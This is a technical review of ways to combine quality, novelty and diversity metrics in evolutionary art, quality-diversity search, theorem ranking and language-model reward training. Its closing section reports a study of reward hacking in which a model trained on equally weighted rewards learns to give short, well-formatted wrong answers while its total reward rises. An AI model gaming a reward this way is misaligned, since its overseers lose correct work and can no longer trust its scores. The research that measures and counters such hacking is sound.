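In *Graph-Based Evolutionary Art*, Machado, Correia and Assunção compared six metrics more systematically. They evolved sets of drawing rules that place squares, circles and triangles, using one metric at a time to guide the search, with 30 runs of 100 generations for each. They also scored the best images from each run on the other five metrics.

| Metric maximised | Typical images |
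|---|---|
| Size of the JPEG file | Colourful circular patterns with strong contrasts |
| Number of contrasting colours | Extremely colourful, shapeless, random-looking |
| Closeness to a fractal dimension of 1.3 | Mostly simple shapes, none of them fractal |
| Closeness to a lacunarity (a measure of gaps) of 0.9 | Mostly simple shapes, none of them fractal |
| Complexity: hard for JPEG to compress but easy for a fractal compressor | Highly structured and mostly monochrome, often circles or spirals |
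| Fit between colour gradients and a bell curve | Structured changes of colour |

The researchers took the two target values, 1.3 and 0.9, from images they liked. The search came close to both targets even when another metric was guiding it, so knowing that an image reached them gave almost no information about it. The bell-curve metric failed at first because an image with very few colours fits a bell curve trivially, and the early runs typically ended with one black square on a white background. Machado and colleagues then set a minimum for the variance of the gradients, and the search produced the colourful images.

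The cross-scoring also showed that two metrics can rise together at first and later diverge. Maximising complexity raised the number of contrasting colours early in the runs, but the number then tended to fall. The complexity metric uses a greyscale copy of the image and gives high scores to sharp edges between black and white. Correlations from the early generations alone would have made complexity look like a usable substitute for the colour metric.

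To combine metrics, Machado and colleagues multiplied their logarithms:

combined score = log(1 + f1) × log(1 + f2) × ...,

where f1, f2 and so on are the scores on the separate metrics. Compared with an ordinary product, the logarithm changes how much each metric counts. If the scores enter the formula in their raw form, doubling the number of colours from 100 to 200 raises the total by 15%, while doubling the bell-curve score from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by 91%.

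They tried every pair of complexity, contrasting colours and the bell curve, and then all three together. They report that the search could optimise the combinations and that the images had the visual characteristics they wanted. This is evidence that the metrics are compatible, but it doesn't show whether other people would prefer the images.

### Adding ranks and mixing objectives

Ranking the outputs on each metric and adding the ranks can discourage the outliers that a Pareto filter lets through, because an outlier's poor ranks count against it. The table applies this method to the noise (A), the template (B), the compromise that no weighted sum can select (C), and two poor outputs (D and E).

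| Output | Novelty | Quality | Rank for novelty | Rank for quality | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (noise) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B (template) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The lowest sum wins, so the search selects C. Rescaling a metric has no effect, because only the order of the scores matters.

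C wins only because D and E are present. Without them, A, B and C all have a rank sum of 4. Rank sums always tie when there are two metrics and every output is Pareto-optimal, because the two metrics then rank the outputs in exactly opposite orders. A rank sum therefore measures how an output compares with the rest of the population, and adding or removing unrelated outputs can change the winner.

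Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, also argue that candidates that optimise one objective and ignore the others are rarely helpful. To focus the search on the most useful trade-offs, they replace the original objectives with linear combinations of them. Suppose one new objective is 0.55 × novelty + 0.45 × quality and the other has the weights reversed. If C scored 0.6 on both original metrics, it would also score 0.6 on both new objectives. A and B would each score 0.55 on one and 0.45 on the other, so C would be the only Pareto-optimal output.

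With C at its actual 0.45, the result is the opposite. C scores 0.45 on both new objectives, so A and B each equal it on one and beat it on the other, leaving only these two, the noise and the template, Pareto-optimal. Mixing the objectives removes outliers when the good compromises lie beyond the line between the extremes, but when they fall short of that line, it brings back the weighted sum's inability to select them.

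### Novelty with fitness or surprise

In tasks that have a goal, researchers have blended novelty with fitness, meaning success at the task. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used the weighted sum

score(i) = (1 − ρ) × fit(i) + ρ × nov(i),

where fit(i) is the fitness of candidate i, nov(i) is its novelty, and ρ runs from 0 (fitness only) to 1 (novelty only). According to *NOVELEAT*, which reviews their results, the search performed best with ρ between 0.4 and 0.9. Both halves of the score were therefore useful, and novelty could have most of the weight.

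This range is surprisingly wide for a weighted sum, likely because novelty changes during the search. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a robot's behaviour has a fitness of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.8, for a score of 0.7. Once the archive contains many similar behaviours, its novelty might fall to 0.1 and its score to 0.35. A behaviour with a fitness of 0.3 and a novelty of 0.6 now scores higher, at 0.45, and replaces it. A fixed ρ can therefore produce several different trade-offs between fitness and novelty during one search.

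Novelty can also be combined with surprise. *Coupling Novelty and Surprise for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) distinguishes novelty search, which rewards unseen solutions, from surprise search, which rewards unexpected ones. If successive robots stop one, two and three metres from the start, a robot that stops at four metres is novel but expected, while one that stops at two metres again is surprising but not novel.

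Each kind of search has reportedly worked well on highly deceptive problems. Combining the two broadens what counts as different but adds no measure of quality, so static could score high on both metrics.

### Keeping the best output of each kind

Quality-diversity search avoids adding quality to diversity. It compares the quality of outputs only with others of the same kind, so noise and a template need not compete. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

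1. Describe every output by a few numbers, called its behaviour descriptor. For an image these might be average brightness and the amount of empty space.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into cells, which together form the archive.
3. Generate some random outputs and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
4. Choose an output from the archive, mutate it, and measure the quality and descriptor of the result.
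5. Keep the new output if its cell is empty or if it has higher quality than the current occupant. Then return to step 4.

These steps don't weight quality against diversity, but whoever chooses the cells decides which differences count. If brightness defines the cells, one face at ten levels of brightness fills ten of them. If entropy defines them, the cell for the highest entropy will probably contain static. The archive also doesn't improve a faulty quality metric. The search that fooled AlexNet already used an archive, which kept the best picture for each category.

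Basing the cells on many properties at once is also hard. A grid with ten divisions per property has 100 cells for two properties, 100,000 for five and 10^16 for 16. Some programs instead fix the number of cells and spread them over the whole space, but the cells then become very large. An archive of 10,000 cells is equivalent to ten divisions per property for four properties, but fewer than two for 16. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) found that two methods with archives of this size, CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA, had a slight advantage on a test problem with four properties but lost it with 8 and 16.

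### A search spread over seven metrics

A search can also ignore quality and try to reach as many combinations of scores as possible. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which matter moves but its total amount stays constant. Each piece of matter carries its own settings for the rules that move it, so different patterns can coexist and compete.

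They described each simulation by how actively its patterns evolved, the size of its video file, and how evenly matter was spread at each of five resolutions. Evolutionary activity sums the squares of all increases in the share of matter carrying a particular group of settings. An increase from 10% to 30% in one step adds 0.04, while a decrease adds nothing.

Maximising any one of these metrics would risk the usual degenerate outputs. Static produces a large video file, and two patterns that repeatedly and completely replaced each other would get the maximum evolutionary activity score at every step. Michel and colleagues instead had the program pick a random target in the space of metrics, find the earlier simulation closest to it, mutate that simulation's settings and run the result. A simulation with an extreme score was therefore one entry in the collection rather than the goal of the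 search.

They divided each metric into five ranges and counted the combinations that at least one simulation reached. Their search reached 576 combinations, while random sampling reached 205. The average distance between simulations, measured on the metrics, was 0.874 for their search and 0.476 for random sampling. These figures show that the search spreads out better than random sampling, but they use the same metrics that guided it. If the count used all seven metrics, there were 78,125 possible combinations, though many may be impossible to reach.

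The researchers also watched videos of the simulations. In some, one group of settings took over all the matter, while in others large patterns seemed to feed on smaller ones. Their informal impression was that the most interesting simulations were balanced across several metrics rather than scoring highest on any one. A person still had to find those simulations in the collection, and Michel and colleagues built a viewing tool for this purpose.

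### What the QD score and the Vendi score can hide

Researchers still want a single number for comparing whole archives, which brings back the trade-off between quality and diversity. The most common choice, the QD score, adds up the highest quality found in each occupied cell.

The Vendi score measures diversity without cells. It starts from a table K that gives the similarity of each pair among n outputs, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If λ1 to λn are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

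VS = exp(−Σ λi log λi).

The Vendi Score (VS) is roughly the number of distinct outputs in a set. Ten identical outputs score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) defines a quality-weighted version, which multiplies VS by the average quality of the outputs.

Both scores can be higher for a worthless set than for a good one. In the table, quality ranges from 0 to 100, copies have a similarity of 1, and any two outputs that are not copies of each other have a similarity of 0 and occupy different cells.

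| Set of outputs | QD score | Quality-weighted Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four different pictures of quality 55 | 220 | 220 |
| Five copies of a template of quality 90, and five different screens of static of quality 10 | 140 | 224 |
| 23 different screens of static of quality 10 | 230 | 230 |

In the mixed set, the template supplies most of the quality, the static supplies most of the diversity, and no output has both. The quality-weighted Vendi score can't show this because it multiplies the average quality by the diversity of the whole set. The QD score ranks this set last, but it adds up low-quality outputs without limit, so enough static scores higher than the four pictures.

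Adding a poor copy of quality 10 to the first set leaves the QD score at 220, because the cell keeps only the better version, but lowers the quality-weighted Vendi score to about 174.

The Vendi score also has a parameter, its order q. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) explains that low values make the score more sensitive to rare features and high values give priority to common ones. The formula above is the case q = 1, which gives the mixed set a diversity of 4.5. At q = 2 its diversity is 3.3, and as q approaches 0 it approaches 6. The choice of q therefore partly determines which sets look diverse, but the final score does not show which value was used.

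### Soft QD and its bandwidth

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis designed a score that a program can maximise directly, without cells. Each output acts like a lamp in the space of behaviour descriptors, with its quality as the brightness, and its light fades with distance. The Soft QD score adds up the strongest light at every point of the space. Because this total is hard to compute, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation that never exceeds it, apart from a constant factor:

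Σ fi − Σ √(fi fj) × exp(−dij²/γ²).

Here fi is the quality of output i and dij is the distance between the descriptors of outputs i and j. The second sum runs over all pairs and penalises outputs that are close together. The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two outputs must be before the penalty becomes small.

Two outputs of quality 80 are at a distance of 1, and moving them to a distance of 2 would reduce the quality of each to 70. With γ² = 1, the move raises the total from 130.6 to 138.7, so the algorithm favours it. With γ² = 0.1, the outputs barely affect each other even at the shorter distance, and the move lowers the total from 160 to 140. With γ² = 50, the move also lowers the total, from 81.6 to 75.4, because the penalty stays large unless the outputs are much farther apart. The bandwidth therefore acts as a weight between quality and distance, although the formula contains no explicit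 weight.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested SQUAD on a task in which 1,024 coloured circles had to reproduce Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. The descriptor recorded five properties, including the circles' average size and colour harmony. As they raised γ² from 0.001 to 50, the Vendi score increased and the average quality fell. They present adjusting γ² as a convenient way for a user to choose a trade-off, but they used 1 for the painting and 0.01 for a task with generated portraits, so a user would need to tune it for each new problem.

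Removing the penalty altogether reduced the QD score from about 5,070 to 90 and the quality-weighted Vendi score from 457 to 91. These figures imply that the pictures were almost identical, with an average quality of about 91, compared with 83 when the penalty was on. In this task, the penalty therefore increased diversity but lowered average quality by about eight points.

The choice of scale for measuring distance also affected the score. SQUAD first stretches the edges of the descriptor space, so that values near 0 or 1 lie much farther apart. Without this step, the quality-weighted Vendi score fell by more than half, to 187.

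### Ten thousand targets

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, turn the problem into one with very many objectives. They scatter perhaps 10,000 target descriptors over the space and treat each as a separate objective. An output's score on a target is its quality multiplied by a factor that shrinks with its distance from the target. A much smaller set of outputs must then cover all the targets, and only the best output's score counts for each target.

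These 10,000 scores must then be combined into one number. Lin and colleagues tried adding up the best score for each target, and also concentrating on the target the set served worst. They tested a smoothed version of each rule, in which outputs other than the current best for a target also affect the result. The table shows average results over ten runs on the Vermeer task, alongside those for SQUAD and CMA-MAEGA.

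| Method | Average quality | Cells filled (%) | Vendi score | QD score | Quality-weighted Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over targets | 65.1 | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5,308 | 109 |
| Sum over targets, smoothed | 76.4 | 6.25 | 4.17 | 5,628 | 319 |
| Worst target | 60.3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 64 | 60 |
| Worst target, smoothed | 76.4 | 6.31 | 4.19 | 5,678 | 320 |
| SQUAD | 83.4 | 5.68 | 5.49 | 5,086 | 457 |
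| CMA-MAEGA | 75.0 | 5.81 | 3.94 | 4,589 | 295 |

Focusing on the worst target put every output in a single cell, although the rule is meant to prevent neglect. This probably happened because the rule considers only one target at a time and guides only the output closest to serving it. The smoothed version of the rule had the highest QD score in the table.

The two overall scores can lead to opposite rankings. The unsmoothed sum beats SQUAD on the QD score, 5,308 to 5,086, but gets less than a quarter of SQUAD's quality-weighted Vendi score. Its Vendi score of 1.67 means that most of its outputs were nearly alike. The QD score doesn't reflect this because it counts only the best output in each cell. The near-duplicates would be a problem for someone who intends to use the whole set, though perhaps not for someone who wants a few excellent examples to choose from.

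The number of cells can also distort the comparison. In a harder task, where the programs had to generate varied portraits of a film-noir detective, Lin and colleagues report a QD score of 3,080 for the smoothed sum and 2,550 for SQUAD. They copied the SQUAD score from the earlier paper, which used 512 cells for this task. The smoothed sum filled 3.71% of its cells. If it also had 512 cells, it filled 19, and those 19 outputs would need an average quality of 162 to reach 3,080, on a scale that nominally ends at 100. Lin and colleagues therefore probably used more cells, in which case the two QD scores are not comparable. The quality-weighted Vendi score, which doesn't depend on cells, was 19 for the smoothed sum and 151 for SQUAD.

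Lin and colleagues also prove that every output in an optimal set is Pareto-optimal over the targets, for both smoothed rules and for the plain sum. This guarantee is weak when there are thousands of targets, because a screen of static can qualify by being the best available output for just one of them. Lin and colleagues weight all targets equally but note that a user could weight them differently, which would require deciding in advance which kinds of output are worth having.

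## Where the weights come from

Weighting the metrics equally is still a choice. Researchers can set weights by hand, calculate them from how much the metrics agree with one another, or fit them to people's past selections.

### Weights set by hand

Most of the searches described so far used hand-set numbers, such as den Heijer's symmetry target and OMNI's penalty for boring tasks. A person who sets a weight can change it after noticing a failure in the outputs. But that person controls only the stated weight, which can be very different from the metric's effective weight.

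A hand-written metric also contains its author's assumptions about which evidence to trust. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) gives an example in which language models searched for a program that solves large 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem has N true-or-false variables and a long list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", that must all hold at once. This search has a definite goal, so it is not fully open-ended. The system still had to rank its designs by a proxy metric, because testing every candidate program on large problems would take too much computation.

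The researchers wrote the first metric themselves. It takes the median number of steps a design needed at each problem size, fits a power law and an exponential curve to these numbers, and extrapolates both to 2,000 variables. The score combines the two predictions, with more weight on the curve that fits better. The system had tested design 247 on at most 320 variables. A power law fitted those results almost perfectly, so the exponential prediction had almost no effect on the score. The metric ranked design 247 second out of 414, ahead of design 340, which came sixth despite having solved problems with 1,810 variables.

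### Weights from agreement

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind OMNI) tried to reduce such errors by collecting many metrics and trusting those that agree. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, receives the research goal, the existing metrics and recent results, and writes a short program that turns a design's test results into a new score. A second agent, the meta-agent, reviews the collection after every 20 proposed designs and advises the first on what the next metric should emphasise. The final collection held 42 metrics, which the paper calls objectives, and the language model wrote 41 of them. Early metrics extrapolated from small problems, while later ones rewarded the largest problem size that a design had solved.

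The weights depend on how similarly the metrics rank the designs. For two metrics, Kendall's tau goes through every pair of designs and computes

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Each metric then gets a weight proportional to

max(median τ with all the other metrics, 0) × 0.9^a,

where a is the number of rounds between its creation and that of the newest metric. A metric that is ten rounds old keeps about 35% of the weight it would otherwise have. A design's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

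The table applies the formula to four metrics of the same age that rank four designs, P, Q, R and S.

| Metric | Ranking, best first | Median τ with the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R, S | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Q, P, R, S | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | P, Q, S, R | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | S, R, Q, P | −0.67 | 0 |

Metric 4 disagrees with the rest and loses its vote, and P wins.

Objective 32 also got a weight of zero because its median correlation with the other metrics was negative. It scored designs by how far they were likely to overshoot their step budget at larger sizes. The disagreement may be because most of the later metrics also rewarded the size already solved, which isn't in the description of objective 32.

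Objective 17's zero weight came from the meta-agent, which can multiply any weight by a number it chooses. The metric's ranking was negatively correlated with the consensus, and it could favour designs that did well on many small problems over designs that solved larger ones. It was also stricter than the tests. The test program stopped as soon as fewer than half of the problems remained unsolved, so successful tests often ended with 49% unsolved. Objective 17 required 40% or less and would have counted those successes as failures.

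### What the agreement-weighted search found

Zhang and colleagues ran the same search with different ways of scoring designs, starting each time from a program that could solve problems with 453 variables. They counted a problem size as solved if a program solved more than half of 100 test problems within its step budget.

| How the search scored designs | Largest size solved after 56 new designs | Largest size solved at the end | New designs |
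|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement weights and meta-agent | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Agreement weights only | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Hand-written metric, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Hand-written metric, run 2 | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| One model-written metric, kept fixed | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |

The hand-written metric produced both the best and the worst of the four long runs, and these differ by a factor of four. The full agreement method had only one run, so the table can't show which method is better. An earlier, larger search with agreement weights reached 1,810 variables, but it merged work from several separate searches, so it isn't directly comparable.

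The hand-written metric also produced the fastest program. On new problems with 1,810 variables, that program needed a median of 68,000 steps, while the two leading designs from the earlier agreement-weighted search needed 125,000 and 113,000. A tuned version of the original program needed about 3.1 million.

Agreement corrected the hand-written metric's mistake about design 247, which the consensus ranked 172nd. The consensus still preserved most of that metric's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.961. The meta-agent's judgement looks less reliable, because in its last review it set the hand-written metric's multiplier to zero, although that metric led to the fastest program in the comparison runs.

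### Errors that the metrics share

Agreement between metrics is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose metrics 1 to 3 in the example all measure novelty, metric 4 measures quality, and P is a screen of static. The formula then gives quality no weight and selects the static. Agreement weighting raises the weights of metrics that correlate with others, so adding near-copies of a metric increases its influence. Beauducel and Kock's correction lowers the weights of correlated metrics instead.

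In the 3-SAT search, a group of 23 closely correlated metrics held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among metrics can reinforce a shared bias, especially when one language model writes all of them. The meta-agent ran on the same model, so it may well have missed the same things.

One of their additional tests gives an example of a shared error. All 42 metrics used results on "planted" problems, which a program builds around a solution chosen in advance. On solvable problems without a planted solution, with a similar ratio of conditions to variables, design 340 needed a median of about 124,000 steps at 640 variables, while the tuned original program needed 71,000. On an easier set of unplanted problems, design 340 was faster. The system was instructed to produce a program that solves hard 3-SAT problems in general.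 Planted problems were a poor sample of these, but comparing the 42 metrics with one another could not have revealed this.

### Weights fitted to mathematicians' choices

People's past choices provide evidence from outside the metrics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors list the main results at the top of many files, and these lists cover 3,205 of about 237,000 theorems. Gangloff also used theorems from curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, and theorems given a name in the documentation.

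He computed 15 features of each theorem, all available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement:

- its length and the number of arguments of four kinds that it takes
- how surprising two language models find its wording, alone and after the preceding text of the file
- how much it differs from earlier results.

The rest describe the proof:

- its length divided by the length of the statement
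- the longest chain of earlier results beneath it
- its size if every earlier result were written out in full
- how evenly the results it uses are spread over the subfields of mathematics
- how much the theorem differs from the results it uses.

Gangloff replaced each score with its percentile within the theorem's subfield. A theorem therefore gains nothing from a long proof if proofs of that length are typical in its subfield.

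He then fitted the weights by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of being singled out = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + S)), where S = w1m1 + w2m2 + ... + w15m15.

The fitting procedure looks for weights that give high probabilities to the theorems people singled out and low probabilities to the rest. The constant b reflects how rare such theorems are. Gangloff always tested the weights on files not used to fit them.

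He reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen theorem from the same subfield that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
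| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, which rated each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without seeing its name. Gangloff also showed it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems. For main results in this smaller set, the judge scored 0.761 and the features 0.748, a statistical tie, and the two together scored 0.790. The 0.761 is not directly comparable with the 0.759 in the table, which comes from the full set, where the task was easier for both the judge and the features. On the same theorems, seeing the proof raised the judge's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 across the three kinds of choice. The judge beat the features only on curated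 lists, which Gangloff attributes to the judge's knowledge of what mathematicians usually teach and survey.

Gangloff also gives counterexamples to single proxies. A routine computation can have a short statement and a long proof, and therefore a high proof-to-statement ratio, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. A theorem's difficulty for an automated prover depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. A reformulation that adds no new fact can be valuable because it shortens many other proofs, and a dull generalisation can be new even though its proof only adapts an old one.

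An AUROC of 0.783 is less useful for picking a few theorems than it may sound, because main results make up only about 1.4% of the library. In a subfield of 10,000 theorems with 135 main results, an average main result would rank below about 2,100 theorems not marked as main results. A program that kept only the top 50 could still keep mostly unmarked theorems.

### One set of weights for different evaluators

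Fitted weights would be of limited use if every group of people needed its own. Gangloff therefore fitted one shared set to all three kinds of choice at once, plus a small adjustment for each. He measured how much predictive signal the shared weights keep:

share kept = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Subfields didn't need their own weights either. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted its choices slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields, probably because a single subfield provides less data.

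The 91–99% figure overstates how well the weights would suit a new group, since each group's choices helped to determine the shared weights. Gangloff also reports that weights fitted to only one kind of choice keep between 73% and 95% of the signal, by the same formula, when used to predict another kind. In another library, Metamath, the weights from Mathlib predicted a list of famous theorems almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (0.769 against 0.778). But they scored 0.416, worse than guessing, for results with names such as "commutative law". These are mostly elementary laws, and the weights give higher scores to theorems with deep proofs.

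The shared weights reward proofs that are long relative to the statement, deep chains of earlier results, several subfields and novelty. The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret than their signs. Chain depth has a weight of 0.49, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of selection by about 1.6 if the other features stay fixed. The size of the written-out proof predicts selection equally well by itself, but its weight is near zero because its correlation with depth is 0.96, and the data cannot determine how much each feature contributes.

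### Prediction and optimisation

All these results concern theorems that people wrote. A search that maximises the fitted score will favour outputs where the prediction fails. For example, the features describe the proof a program submits, not the shortest possible one, so a program could score well on length, depth and breadth by proving a trivial statement with a needless detour through several subfields. Mathematicians rarely write such proofs, so weights fitted to their choices are unlikely to penalise them.

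Gangloff tested the weights on theorems that curators added to the lists after the cut-off date, and they gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. But the test covered only theorems people wrote, and he did not use the weights to guide a search. Zhang and colleagues did run a search, but they derived their weights from agreement among metrics, not from people's choices.

The direct test came much earlier, in *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* by Ekárt, Joó and colleagues (2012). An earlier study of four users, *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art* by Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov, had picked two aesthetic measures that seemed to follow people's selections and used them to evolve more images, but it reported no ratings of the results. In the 2012 study, 137 participants completed 498 sessions and rated what the automatic search produced.

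Each participant repeatedly chose two of 16 greyscale images as parents for the next generation, for at least 25 generations. The program tracked four measures:

- how well changes in brightness fit a bell curve
- how hard the image is to compress, relative to the formula that generates it
- the entropy of its brightness levels, divided by the compressed length of the formula
- the average entropy of its four quarters, divided by the entropy of the whole.

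For each of the six pairs of measures, the program counted how many of the participant's new choices were Pareto-optimal on that pair when compared with the two previous choices. It then used the pair with the highest count as two separate objectives for 16 generations of automatic evolution. This is a coarse form of fitting, since it only selects which two measures to use.

Participants followed their pair of measures over 79% of the time, but very few were really satisfied with the image the automatic search produced. One participant disliked their automatic image even though it scored better than their own favourite on both measures.

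The main cause was noise, or random static, which was one of the basic patterns the program used to build images. Static scored highest of all the patterns on three measures (tied on one) and fourth highest on the other. It appeared in only 40 of the images people had evolved and submitted as their best, but 320 times in the automatic ones, and it dominated 64.5% of the automatic images that participants disliked. Ekárt and colleagues point out that people could avoid static throughout and still appear to follow the measures consistently.

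The 79% is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two measures are unrelated, there is a 61% chance that neither of two earlier random images beats a new random image on both. Choosing the best of six pairs of measures afterwards raises that figure.

Ekárt and colleagues then removed static from the basic patterns and ran 24 more sessions. Eight participants liked the automatic image at least somewhat, ten were neutral and six disliked it. The measures hadn't changed, so the improvement probably came from removing the outputs on which they failed. However, the sample is small, and only a third of participants liked the result.

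### Refitting on the search's own outputs

Researchers can check the fitted weights by running a search with them and showing people its highest-scoring outputs mixed with lower-scoring ones. If the AUROC for predicting these new choices falls from 0.78 to near 0.5, the weights worked only on the kind of output people make. Researchers can then refit the weights with the new choices included, run the search again and test the predictions on the next batch. OMNI suggests a similar cycle for retraining a judge model.

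None of these studies completed such a cycle. Ekárt and colleagues had the ratings for a first refit, but they removed the static by hand instead. Refitting the four measures might not have been enough. Static scored high on all of them, so penalising it would also have penalised detailed images that people liked. The program would probably have needed a new measure to separate the two.

Gangloff came closest with a test on 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A language model wrote variants of each theorem, such as special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, and a prover confirmed that the variants were true. The model did not optimise the variants for the score, so this was a milder test than a search. The table shows how often each method ranked the original theorem first, typically among six candidates.

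| Method | Original ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 21 |
| Weights fitted to main results | 28 |
| Judge model | 34 |
| Weights refitted on theorems and variants | 55 |
| The same, without surprise in the context of the file | 33 |

The original weights did little better than chance. They depend heavily on statement length, which separates main results from small lemmas. But length is misleading for comparing variants of a statement, because the weaker versions and generalisations are longer than the original.

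Refitting appeared to solve the problem mostly because of the features that measure how surprising a statement is given the preceding text of its file. People wrote that text to lead up to the original theorem, so it made the original less surprising. A program that produces a new theorem would have no such text.

Gangloff then removed these features and the argument counts, and refitted the weights with one type of variant left out each time. On the type left out, the refitted weights ranked the original above the variant in 55% of pairs for weaker versions, 56% for generalisations and only 16% for special cases. Guessing would give 50%. The weights reflected how the language model builds each type of variant rather than what made the original worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues' retrained classifier had likewise learned to recognise a particular generator. Refitted weights therefore need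 testing on a later batch, preferably one from a different generator.

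## Weighted rewards in language-model training

Language-model developers routinely train on weighted sums of metrics, and they call each metric a reward. They commonly reward answers for being correct, following a required format and being short enough, and some teams also reward diversity.

Most experiments on combined rewards use mathematics or programming tasks. These tasks have checkable answers, so they are not open-ended, but the answers let researchers see when the combined score rises while quality falls.

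### How GRPO uses a weighted sum

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards each response by how it compares with others to the same prompt. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight.
2. A program scores each response on every reward and computes the weighted sum r = w1r1 + w2r2 + ... + wKrK.
3. The program converts each sum into an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
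4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

Step 3 uses only the sum, not the score profile. Suppose a model earns 1 point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. In a group of eight responses, two are correct but badly formatted and too long, so each has a sum of 1. The other six are wrong but meet the format and length requirements, so each has a sum of 2. Each correct response gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one gets 0.58, so training makes correct answers less likely.

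Dividing by the standard deviation also means that multiplying every reward in a group by the same number has no effect on the advantages.

### Equal weights for accuracy, format and length

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, saw this when they trained models on mathematics problems and weighted these three rewards equally. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average sum of the rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses also became much shorter, and wrong answers that met both formal requirements soon dominated.

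Responses of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward, so it did not favour very short answers as such. The reward then fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, where the program cut the response off. A long attempt that reached this limit also lost the format reward, because it had no closing tag. A quick guess avoided both losses. Once most groups contained few correct answers, accuracy also had little effect on the advantages, which made recovery difficult.

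The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged over three sets of test problems. Scores range from 0 to 100. The two middle methods are earlier ways of changing the reward weights during training.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
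| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| More weight on low-scoring rewards | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Equal weights cut accuracy by about a third but raised the mean by almost 30 points. Adaptive weights restored accuracy with a lower mean than equal weights, so anyone choosing between these two models by the mean would pick the one that solves far fewer problems. On the AIME competition problems, the hardest set, accuracy was 26.0% before training, 6.8% with equal weights and 32.0% with adaptive weights.

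Equal weights do not always lower accuracy. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and to 18.6% with adaptive ones.

### Weights that change during training

The adaptive method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps a running average of each reward and multiplies three factors:

- shortfall = softplus(ks × (average of all rewards − average of this reward))
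- volatility = 1 + λ × (standard deviation of this reward / average of this reward)
- progress = softplus(−kp × recent change in this reward's average).

Here softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The constants ks, kp and λ set how strongly each factor responds. A reward's weight is the product of its three factors, rescaled so that the weights average 1. Rewards that are low, variable or no longer improving therefore gain weight.

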